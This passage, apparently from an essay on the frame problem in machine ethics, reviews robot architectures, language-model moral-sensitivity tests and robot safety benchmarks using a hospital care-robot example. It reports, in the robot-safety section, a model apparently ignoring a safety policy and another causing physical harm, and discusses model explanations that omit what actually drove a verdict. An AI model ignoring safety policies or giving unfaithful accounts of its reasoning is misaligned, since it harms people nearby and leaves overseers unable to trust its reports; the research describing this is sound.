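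The contexts' logical conditions stop Dreyfus's regress, as any fixed cue does, but designers must write them all in advance. Dennis and colleagues also require that contexts which can apply together never assign different values to the same thing, and they leave conflicting contexts for future work. This requirement would exclude one of the most important cases on the hospital ward. For the patient who is saving her tablets, a delivery context and an overdose context would both apply, and they would assign very different values to giving her another tablet.

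### When a question bypasses moral reasoning

A robot can also have the right fact and a working moral reasoner but fail to use them in time. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, found this fault in DIARC, a robot architecture with components for language, perception, planning and moral reasoning.

When someone gives a DIARC robot a spoken order, the robot converts the speech to text and the text to logic. It then works out what the speaker wants, since "Can you get the ball?" is usually a request, and identifies the objects the speaker mentioned. If the order is clear, the order goes to the component that checks for forbidden actions. But if "the box" could mean either of two boxes, the robot used to ask which one the speaker meant before making this moral check.

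Suppose someone orders such a robot to punch "the student", and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob. The robot would refuse to punch either of them, but its question implies that it is willing to punch one, because people normally ask only for information they need. In earlier studies, people who observed exchanges like this were more likely to think the robot considered the action permissible. They also came to see the action as more permissible themselves.

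Jackson and Williams changed the order of the steps. The robot now makes a temporary copy of its knowledge and simulates every interpretation of the order inside it, rejecting those that are forbidden or impossible. What it does next depends on how many remain:

- If several remain, it asks the speaker to choose among those only.
- If one remains, it says that it assumes the speaker meant this one, and carries it out.
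- If none remain, it explains why it cannot do any of them.

For instance, when a person asks for "the vase" and the robot is not allowed to fetch the fragile one, the robot says so, adds that it will get the plastic one instead, and then fetches it.

To test the change, Jackson and Williams recruited 81 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 80, excluding one who failed an attention check. Each participant watched one of two videos. In both, an office worker alone with a Pepper robot tells it to steal the cash box. In the control video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The participants then rated the robot and the request on continuous scales.

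The results supported all four predictions. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are if the predicted difference exists than if there is no difference.

| Prediction about the new response | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| People will think the robot more intelligent | 797.6 |
| People will find the response more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| People will think the robot considers the theft less permissible | 12,924.4 |
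| People will consider the theft less permissible themselves | 18.7 |

The evidence is weakest for the last prediction, though a factor of 18.7 is still strong. This was one of the effects that concerned Jackson and Williams most. The experiment used a single scripted scene and asked for opinions, so it does not show that anyone would behave differently. It also had no group that saw the request without either response, so it cannot show whether the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or only avoided weakening it, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge.

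The care robot could easily make the original mistake. If a nurse asks for "the tablets" and there are two bottles on the trolley, the robot might ask which bottle she wants, and she could reasonably take the question to mean that the robot has no objection to delivering either one. With the new method, the robot would first simulate giving the patient each drug. But it would reject the drug the patient had refused only if its designers had already forbidden it to deliver refused drugs and it retrieved the record of the refusal.

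Simulation also takes a lot of computation when an order is vague. Jackson and Williams give the example "Take the thing to the place." In a room with 50 objects and 20 places to put them, that order has 1,000 interpretations. They suggest asking a more general question in such cases. They also warn that other parts of a robot's language system may bypass moral reasoning too.

### Comparing cases and competing for attention

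Other researchers have tried to make DIARC less dependent on lists of forbidden actions. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a kitchen robot that has to bring someone a knife for cutting a tomato. Before it approaches the person from behind, the robot compares its plan with three stored scenes. In one, an attacker surprises someone with a baseball bat. In another, someone arrives unexpectedly with flowers. In the third, a person carrying a hot saucepan warns others while passing behind them.

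The similarity scores are 0.4465 for the bat, 0.4285 for the flowers and 0.2910 for the saucepan. Because the closest match is an attack, the robot changes its plan to warn the person first. The saucepan then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. The robot doesn't need a stored rule about knives in kitchens, which makes the method attractive for situations nobody has foreseen.

However, the bat was ahead of the flowers by only 0.018. If the flowers had come first, the robot would have walked up behind the person silently, carrying a knife. The scores depend on which details the descriptions contain, such as whether an object could serve as a weapon. Likewise, the care robot's errand will resemble a routine delivery if its description omits the refusal, and forced medication if the description includes it. Sarathy and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept, and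 list computational complexity and the management of stored episodes among the unsolved problems.

Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin based their design for a care robot on LIDA, the global workspace architecture. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as a medical system that uses sensor data and combines built-in principles with learning, but they could not assign it to any one ethical theory. They say that its evaluation compared its behaviour with laws or similar rules. Such a test can reveal that a robot has overlooked a fact only if the testers include that fact in a scenario. Like other global workspace designs, this one can use a month-old refusal only if the refusal wins the competition for attention.

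### How most systems get their facts

These examples are fairly typical. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that only 27 per cent processed their input automatically. For the rest, someone had to prepare the input by hand in some way. About a third used data from real or simulated sensors. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios, and there were no shared benchmarks for comparing the machines.

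Only two of the 48 systems relied on particularism alone, although a few others combined it with another theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that a particularist machine would have to recognize whether each feature of a situation matters morally in that case and what difference it makes. General rules are easier to program, but as the tower robot shows, a machine that uses them must also recognize when they apply.

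Nearly three-quarters of the systems in the survey were not designed for any particular domain, which complicates the usual picture of small, hand-built domains. Their builders mostly proposed general methods and tested them on limited examples, if at all. These methods might work more widely, but those given only prepared cases have not yet been tested on the relevance problem. The survey dates from 2020 and covers machines with explicit ethical theories, so it does not show what large language models can do.

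Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine studies in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* In one, the agent's only decision was which of two coloured keys to fetch. In another, it chose among four predefined ways of interacting with other agents. Six of the studies aimed to build artificial moral agents, and only one of those six included a dedicated validation, in which 64 participants assessed how ethical, persuasive and engaging a conversational agent seemed. This validation did not test whether the agent noticed what mattered.

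This evidence deserves less weight than the larger survey. It comes from a bachelor's thesis by a single reviewer, who used an AI tool to help extract information and did not independently check the original studies' claims. He also excluded systems that use neural networks. The thesis is most useful for its concrete examples, which agree with Tolmeijer and colleagues' findings from a broader sample.

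### Learning new reasons from feedback

If designers cannot list every morally relevant fact in advance, a robot might learn some of them later. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes agents that learn new moral reasons from correction. These agents combine reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, with a separate component for moral reasoning.

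Her example is a robot that must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may get in its way, and people sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot reasons with default rules that lead from facts to obligations:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

It can also learn which rule takes priority when it cannot follow both. Once it has worked out its obligations, other components make sure it meets them. One can block actions that would push a person off the bridge, while another has learned how to carry out a rescue.

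At first, the robot may have no rule about people in the water, so it continues with its delivery while someone drowns. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot adds a rule based on that reason and applies it to later cases with the same morally relevant facts. This improves on Arkin's guilt variable because the robot learns which fact it should have acted on, rather than just becoming more cautious.

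Dargasz describes this as learning to recognize a new kind of reason. In the bridge example, though, the robot must be able to represent and detect that someone is in the water before it can use the new rule. The feedback therefore lets the robot treat more facts as reasons without expanding the range of facts it can detect. For example, a new rule about rescues would not enable a robot to tell a person in the water from a floating branch.

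The evidence is also at an early stage. Dargasz built a first prototype, tested it in simulated bridge worlds and called the results promising, although the experiments revealed limitations. The moral judge in these simulations was a rule-based program, so someone had already written down the reasons the robot was supposed to learn. The tests could therefore show that the robot learns from correction, but not how well a human judge would notice what it had missed.

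A human judge could still help the care robot with the patient who swallows her tablets in silence. A senior nurse who compared the day's deliveries with the patients' records might notice the old refusal and tell the robot that it should have checked. The robot could then learn to treat refusals as reasons, provided that it could already represent them. For the patient who is saving her tablets, the nurse would first need to hear about the remark. If the robot had stored the remark only as words, with no proposition connecting the tablets in the drawer to a risk of overdose, it would have no representation to which it could apply her correction.

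## Whether language models find what matters morally

A language model could supply a connection that the robots described so far have lacked. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including accounts of people who secretly saved up tablets for an overdose. If the care robot passed the patient's remark about her drawer to a language model along with the nurse's order, the model would probably produce a warning, although nobody had written a rule about drawers. It is less clear how reliably the model would do this if the remark were one record among thousands and nothing in the order suggested danger.

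### How attention weighs a text

A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. For every token, attention computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To score how much token j matters to token i, the model multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then scales the scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

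wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the scaled score, and the sum covers every token that token i can draw on. In a model that writes text, these are token i and the tokens before it. The model averages the values using these weights and uses the result to update its representation of token i.

Suppose each ward record were a single token and the nurse's order came after four of them. With these invented scores, and leaving out the order itself, the weights would be:

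| Record | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The patient refused this drug a month ago | 3 | 0.64 |
| The doctor renewed the prescription on Monday | 2 | 0.24 |
| The tablets are in the second drawer | 1 | 0.09 |
| The battery is at 61 per cent | 0 | 0.03 |

The scores result from training, and no programmer chooses them. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm improves its predictions by adjusting the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values. If earlier mentions of a refusal help to predict what people write next about a drug, the model learns to give them more weight. A transformer also has many layers, so one layer can combine information about the refusal and the patient's empty stomach, and a later layer can use the result.

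This looks like an answer to the relevance problem. The weight of a record depends on its context, so the same refusal can matter a lot on a drug round and little when the robot is mopping. The standard of relevance also comes from a history of successes and failures, which avoids the circle that Fodor found in heuristics.

Dennett wanted a system that ignores most of its knowledge, whereas standard attention scores everything in the input and gives most of it little weight. At 20 tokens each, the robot's ten thousand facts would take up 200,000 tokens, and each attention operation would score about 20 billion pairs of tokens. This is feasible only because modern hardware computes many scores in parallel.

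Long inputs can also spread the weights thinly. If ten thousand more records with a score of 0 joined the four in the table, the refusal's weight would fall from 0.64 to 0.002. It would need a score of about 9.2 to regain half the total weight. Links in ACT-R similarly weaken as records accumulate. A trained model can learn scores that far apart, so it may still find the refusal, but a longer input requires a larger gap between the scores.

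The model's general knowledge about drugs and refusals is spread across the parameters it learned in training, so it doesn't have to look that knowledge up. The patient refused after training ended, so the robot has to include the refusal in the model's input. If the ward's records are too long to include in full, another program has to select from them, and the relevance problem arises again.

### Whether learned association is enough

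Learned association can narrow a search. Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, using a simulated home with about 450 objects and more than 14,000 relations between them. At each step, their program listed every possible action in batches of up to 100. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, picked the most promising action in each batch and then the best of those picks. A typical planner treats the labels "key" and "object1" alike, but a language model is likely to connect a key with a locked door.

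The system completed 69 per cent of its attempts at ten household tasks when the model first drafted a plan to guide it, and 41 per cent when it did not. An earlier system, ProgPrompt, completed 47 per cent. The program had already listed all the options, so the model only had to choose among them. Borro and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models struggle with planning problems whose labels have been disguised, which suggests that the models rely heavily on word associations.

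Pim Haselager and J. F. H. van Rappard argued in 1998, long before the transformer, that neural networks inherit the frame problem. Among other things, they doubted that networks could handle large amounts of structured information. In 2010, Samuels likewise held that the hard questions about relevance face any theory of the mind, not just the classical one. The doubt about scale now looks much weaker, since language models handle long and intricate documents. Samuels's point still holds, because a network also needs some way to bring the right facts together.

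In Chow's example, a football result bears on whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. A language model that receives the result and a description of the friend's habits can probably make the connection, even if no one has written about that friend. This is an advance on a programmer's list of what affects what. But the model can do it only if both facts are in its input, and Fodor argued that the relevant facts could come from anywhere.

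### A city guide with ten facts

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the relevance problem into a written test. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, ice cream at a shopping mall, delayed trains, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The model is then told that the path near a café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. It has to revise the route and take into account the train delays, which hardly mattered at first.

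Oka ran the test five times each on 12 models and a compressed version of one of them. The answers could earn up to 10 points on each of six criteria, such as selecting information and adapting to changes.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
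| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 28–28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi 3, compressed | 19.0 | 19–19 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0–0 |

Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to give meaningful and stable answers to the problem. The large gap between the best and worst models shows that the task is not trivial. However, GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, though Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. The prompt also includes no map or location for the library, so there is no correct route, and a fluent answer may earn marks for sounding sensible.

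A more serious limitation for a care robot is that the prompt supplied all the relevant facts in a list of ten. R1D1 would have had a much easier task with a short list that included the bomb. The task was also not a moral one. A conscientious guide who knew that an apartment building might collapse would ask whether anyone had warned the residents, but in the test the building matters only because it may affect the route.

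### Cases that arrive already sorted

Most tests of moral judgement give language models the morally relevant details instead of making them find those details. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025. Almost all the studies did this, and only one required models to extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

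Writers who package test cases leave out irrelevant facts. They also use loaded words such as "steal" and end with a question that makes the dilemma obvious, as Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters*. Readers expect a short story to mention only what matters, so whatever it includes looks important. A packaged version of the care robot's errand might be: "A patient has refused a drug. A nurse orders a robot to give it to her. Should the robot obey?" A model that can answer this question may still overlook the refusal in a month of ward records.

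A third of the studies in the survey examined moral sensitivity, some only indirectly, by varying the cases and checking whether the answers changed. Only three tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. Most set-ups cannot test this because they end after the model's first answer. But the care robot's best option may be to ask the patient whether she still objects.

### Burying the relevant facts

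*Discerning What Matters* compared models with people on packaged and unpackaged cases. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 cases from published research. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each question, without knowing who or what wrote them.

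The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. It added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the pairs.

Kilov and colleagues reported the results as coefficients in a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how likely one competitor is to beat another. If β is a language model's coefficient and lay people have a coefficient of 0, the language model's answer should win with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). Converting the coefficients for the first question, on identifying relevant features, gives these chances of beating the lay answer:

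| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four of the six models beat lay people at finding the morally relevant features of the published cases, but none did on the new cases, and three were significantly worse. No model differed significantly from lay people there in giving reasons for the features or drawing an overall conclusion. This fits Briggs's claim that a good ethical reasoner can still fail because of its inputs.

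The effect is smaller than the change of winners suggests, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won about two comparisons in five. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used only the first answer from each model. The philosophers, whose answers went through a similar selection, did no better than the lay people.

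The experiments cannot separate the effect of irrelevant details from the effect of novelty. Models may have seen the published cases in training, so they may have done better on those partly from memory. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also helped to rewrite the new cases, which may have given it an advantage. With only 12 cases, mostly about personal relationships, the results are a reason to distrust packaged tests but a poor basis for ranking the models.

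### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models have done better, though on a different kind of test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then asked again after adding a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant anecdote, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat. If none of the additions matters morally, a morally sensitive model should list much the same features.

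The researchers compared the lists by using a separate model to turn each feature into numbers and then calculating cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20. The floor, which was the similarity between lists for unrelated cases, was between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemma 4 31B also stayed well above their floors. As a check, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from 2024, which scored near or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions.

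This is good evidence that irrelevant material doesn't easily distract current models, but much weaker evidence that they will find every fact that matters. The method matches each feature with its closest counterpart in the other list and averages the similarity scores. Suppose a model lists five features of a clean case. After the additions, four of them still have close matches, at 0.87, but the fifth has disappeared, and its closest match scores only 0.61, no better than a match from an unrelated case. The average is still 0.82, which is within the range that the eight models achieved. Even if the missing feature were the patient's refusal, its absence would barely lower the score.

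Kilov and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation: a model that always produced the same generic list would look perfectly stable. The additions did change the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. The researchers interpret this as the models dividing the same content more or less finely, but they cannot rule out that some of the changes were moral. The new study also had no human comparison, so it does not show whether the 2026 models would outperform the lay people tested in 2025.

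A model that lists the same features each time may still change its verdict. The anecdotes came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which had placed them before moral questions put to older or smaller models. In cases with a clearly better option, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant anecdotes reduced Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the better action by more than 30 per cent. The anecdotes affected GPT-4.1 less, and in several tests they had no significant effect on it.

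Irrelevant circumstances may sway people too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, though critics question some of this research. The two studies had no models in common, so they do not show whether a 2026 model could list the right features and still change its decision because of an anecdote.

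### Robots and everyday hazards

A robot has to find relevant facts in what it sees as well as in text. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether the models that run robots recognize physical dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with "constitutions", lists of safety rules in ordinary language that other models had generated from examples of undesirable situations.

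Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based the second version partly on reports from American hospitals (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must choose the most likely injury from four options, judge how severe it would be, and say whether a proposed action would reduce the risk.

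In text scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury with 92.3 per cent accuracy on average. They were worse at predicting the effects of actions. The best models scored 74 per cent on whether an action would make the situation safer and 66 per cent on how severe the remaining risk would be. On short generated videos of similar accidents, GPT-5 recognized risks 40 per cent less accurately than in text and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 27 per cent less accurately, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell modestly.

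In another part of the benchmark, a model must point to objects in a picture that it may handle under a physical limit, such as needing both arms for anything over 10 kilograms. The models violated these limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. A robotics model fine-tuned on just 200 examples violated them less often than any of the others, so part of the weakness may come from a lack of suitable training.

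The difference between text and video matters on a ward, where a model may know from its training that saving up tablets is dangerous, yet fail to recognize what is happening when it sees a patient slip one into a drawer. Even the text questions hint at what is relevant, because a model can infer from a list of four injuries that someone may get hurt. The benchmark also covers only physical harm, so it would not test whether a robot notices that a patient has refused a drug.

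These scores date from September 2025, and newer models have since controlled robots in other tests. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions, one of which was to mutilate a human-shaped object. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused that instruction in most trials. The paper does not list GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that did so. The object could not be hurt, so the models may have refused because they associate a human shape with an injured person, though refusing may also be a sensible precaution. The instruction also named the harmful act, so the models did not have to discover it.

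*LEASH* (2026) tests an added safety layer for robots that use language models as planners. With this layer, four of the models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) completed 84.62 per cent of their physical tasks safely and caused no observed harm. But each had only 13 runs, and a robot that caused harm in one run out of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 13 without an incident. Grok 4.7 caused harm in 38.46 per cent of its physical runs even with the added layer, striking the tabletop and the robot's own wrist camera. In some simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy, which is a different failure from lacking the relevant information.

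In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when it is uncertain. Requesting help is close to what the care robot needs, but a robot that has overlooked the refusal may not be uncertain. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the company's release contained no independent test results.

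### Whether the stated reasons moved the verdict

Suppose a language model tells the care robot to withhold the tablets and writes a paragraph about the patient's right to refuse. This is explicit moral reasoning only if the patient's refusal helped produce the decision. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what determined the answer. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the justifications gave the real reasons for the verdicts.

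An experiment with irrelevant anecdotes gives reason to doubt that language models find what matters morally. Shaw and colleagues asked models to judge 250 real personal conflicts from an online forum and add a short explanation. With unpleasant anecdotes, the share of cases in which Gemma 3 4B blamed everyone rose by 7.1 per cent. The anecdote made the difference in those extra cases, so a complete explanation would have to mention it, even though an unrelated story about a foul smell is no reason to blame anyone. An explanation that cited only people's conduct would sound better but omit part of the cause. Haidt's work on moral judgement suggests that people's explanations can be incomplete in the same way.

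Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the verdict because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones. But the verdict can also draw directly on the anecdote, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it.

A model's written reasoning sometimes seems to explain its answer. Jindal and colleagues showed a model a picture of a climbing rope that was smoking from friction, told it not to touch anything hot from friction, and asked it to point to the items that met this constraint. The model wrote that it should avoid the glowing part of the rope, then pointed to that part. Its reasoning shows that it had taken the request to be for items that broke the constraint. After fine-tuning, the model listed the objects one by one and gave a safe answer. Jindal and colleagues describe such reasoning as transparent, but they trained the model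 to follow a template and penalized it for pointing at forbidden objects. Neither step directly tests whether the model used the list to reach its answer.

A hospital could test the care robot's reasons by running the same delivery in simulation with and without the record of the refusal. If the robot held the tablets back both times but gave a different reason when the record was missing, the refusal probably did not decide the matter. A program could also remove each of the ten thousand records in turn to find which ones changed the decision, but this would take ten thousand runs and could still miss facts that made a difference only in combination.

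## Does the argument rule out explicit moral reasoning by machines?

Removing records one at a time could show which facts moved one robot's decision about one delivery. The frame problem seems to support a much broader claim about machines in general:

1. To reason morally in an open setting, a reasoner must find the morally relevant facts.
2. Any fact may turn out to be morally relevant.
3. No artificial system can search an unbounded stock of facts in time to act.
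4. So no artificial system can reason morally in open settings.

As stated, the argument doesn't rule out explicit moral reasoning by machines. Even if any fact may be relevant, a machine doesn't have to search all of them to find the relevant ones, because an index or a learned association can lead straight to a record. The opening premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that moral reasoning requires all the relevant facts, in which case nobody has ever reasoned morally, or that it requires only enough of them for a competent decision. On the second reading, the argument works only if no machine can find enough, which is much harder to show.

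A reasoner who misses a fact is also still reasoning. A nurse who weighs a patient's pain against a drug's side effects, unaware that the patient has refused the drug, is thinking about right and wrong, though she may reach the wrong answer. The conclusion should therefore be that machines cannot reason well about morality in open settings. That claim comes in three strengths:

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
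|---|---|---|
| In principle | No possible machine could find enough of the relevant facts | A design that could, even if nobody has built it |
| Reliability | Nobody can rely on a machine to find them in an open setting | Good results from realistic tests in such settings |
| Design | A particular design misses particular kinds of fact | Evidence that this design finds them |

The design version of the argument is true of several architectures. For example, Soar does not search its memory when an order seems clear, and ACT-R can fail to recall an old refusal if the memory's activation has fallen below the retrieval threshold. These faults don't show that every machine must fail, because engineers may be able to repair them one by one.

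### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue for a limit in principle. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

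Passamonti's argument concerns explicit ethical agents that have inferred their principles from data. Such an agent has to determine whether an action has a moral property such as permissibility, and whether it is consistent with the agent's earlier commitments. His example is a military drone that is committed to destroying military targets, minimizing collateral damage and respecting international law. It has already decided to strike an air base when civilians gather beside the target, perhaps as human shields. If the drone's new calculation never finishes, it will carry out the planned strike without having decided to do so in the new circumstances. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. Since he thinks a moral agent must be able to decide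 in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

Turing's theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it stops, but engineers can often prove that a particular program does. A program that tests two options against three commitments, with a fixed procedure for each test, runs six tests and stops. Designers can also add a timer, so that if there is no verdict after two seconds, the drone aborts, or the care robot keeps the tablets and calls a nurse. Stopping at a time limit can still be a moral decision. An officer who calls off a strike because she has run out of time to think has decided responsibly, and a machine could represent her reason, that an unfinished judgement doesn't justify killing.

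It is relatively easy to check that systems that learn from data will finish computing. A transformer performs a limited number of operations for each token, and its operators can cap the number of tokens, so it always finishes. Passamonti is right that people cannot easily inspect what such a system has learned, which makes its answer hard to predict, but the system will still produce an answer.

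Passamonti's standard would also exclude people, who sometimes freeze, faint or put off a decision until it is too late. No test could guarantee that a given officer never will, although Passamonti writes that a human operator "would always decide", even if only to carry on. He grants that the halting problem does not make all the drone's decisions incomputable, so even on his account the drone could decide well nearly every time. His example also doesn't involve the relevance problem, because the drone has already detected the civilians and connected them with its commitments. A drone with the care robot's weakness would finish its calculation promptly and strike without taking the civilians into account.

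### Relevance as something only organisms can do

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) contrast the "large world" of organisms, where problems are ill-defined and clues ambiguous, with the "small world" of an algorithm, where somebody has already fixed the symbols, the goal and the possible actions. An organism has to turn a piece of the large world into a small one before it can apply any rules. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization. They argue that no algorithm can capture it completely, because relevant features have no common property that a program could test for and nobody can list them all in advance. Like Dreyfus and Fodor, they also argue that limiting a search leads to a regress and that heuristics presuppose a judgement of relevance.

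Jaeger and colleagues also explain how living things escape these difficulties. A cell makes the enzymes that drive the reactions that replenish its enzymes, and it dies if this cycle stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, which gives it goals that no designer assigned. An organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities it finds in its surroundings then keep shaping one another. The paper's central claim is that no algorithm can fully capture this process. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the ability to escape the difficulties to all organisms, including bacteria.

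Their argument doesn't rule out human reasoners, since people are organisms. But people realize relevance imperfectly, and a machine that did this no better would be good enough for most purposes. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, and describe their argument as one about incompleteness. They compare it with Kurt Gödel's theorems, which imply that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Mathematicians still prove many theorems in such systems. Similarly, a robot could find the refusal, the fever and the tablets in the drawer even if there were always some other relevant fact it would miss.

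Jaeger and colleagues argue that if nothing is good or bad for a machine, nothing can be relevant to it. But a robot on a ward needs to know what is relevant to the patient, and having a stake in its own survival would not be enough to give it that knowledge. A bacterium has such a stake, for example, but cannot distinguish a refusal from a joke. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a machine that cares about nothing cannot care about a patient. That may be a good reason to deny that the robot is a moral agent, but it is a weaker reason to think the robot cannot retrieve the right record.

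In a blog review of *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a critic objects that the argument relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information. The critic explores whether a computational account of relevance could survive under a broader definition of computation, but does not show that it could.

### What complexity theory rules out

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studied how quickly the work of moral reasoning grows as a problem gets larger. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. If the work doubles with each added item, the problem soon becomes unmanageable. An intractable problem may still have a method that always finishes, but the answer can come far too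 late. An undecidable problem has no method that works in every case.

One of Stenseke's examples is an agent that wants the plan with the best outcome. He gives it an oracle that instantly reports how good any plan would turn out, so the agent never has to predict anything. It still has to compare the plans. Actions can interact, as when two drugs are each safe but dangerous together, so the agent cannot just add up the values of single actions. The order may matter too. If no action occurs twice, the number of plans grows like this:

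| Possible actions | At most two actions, in order | Any number of actions, order ignored | Any number of actions, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million plans a second, the last entry would take about 210,000 years.

Stenseke collected many other results on problems that the main moral theories pose, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Exact prediction from a large network of probabilities is intractable in general, and so is approximating the answer within guaranteed limits. Planning over an unlimited future is undecidable when the agent can only partly observe the world. Agents that follow general rules face a similar problem, because no method can determine for every statement of first-order logic whether it could be true.

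The word "perfect" is important, because the conclusion depends on how much one demands. Stenseke assumed that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe and nobody has proved. It implies that for some problems, checking a proposed solution is quick but finding one is not. He also required exact solutions and counted the work in the worst case. Relaxing these demands makes many problems manageable:

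- **Small problems.** With four possible actions, the agent has to compare only 64 ordered plans.
- **Limits on one part of the problem.** With 20 actions but no plan longer than two, there are only 400. Some other problems are likewise hard only in one respect, and remain manageable if that part stays small while the rest grows.
- **Approximation.** For some problems, fast methods guarantee a result within a known distance of the best one. This may not be close enough. Stenseke imagined a dilemma whose best solution is worth 100 and whose best approximation is worth 50.

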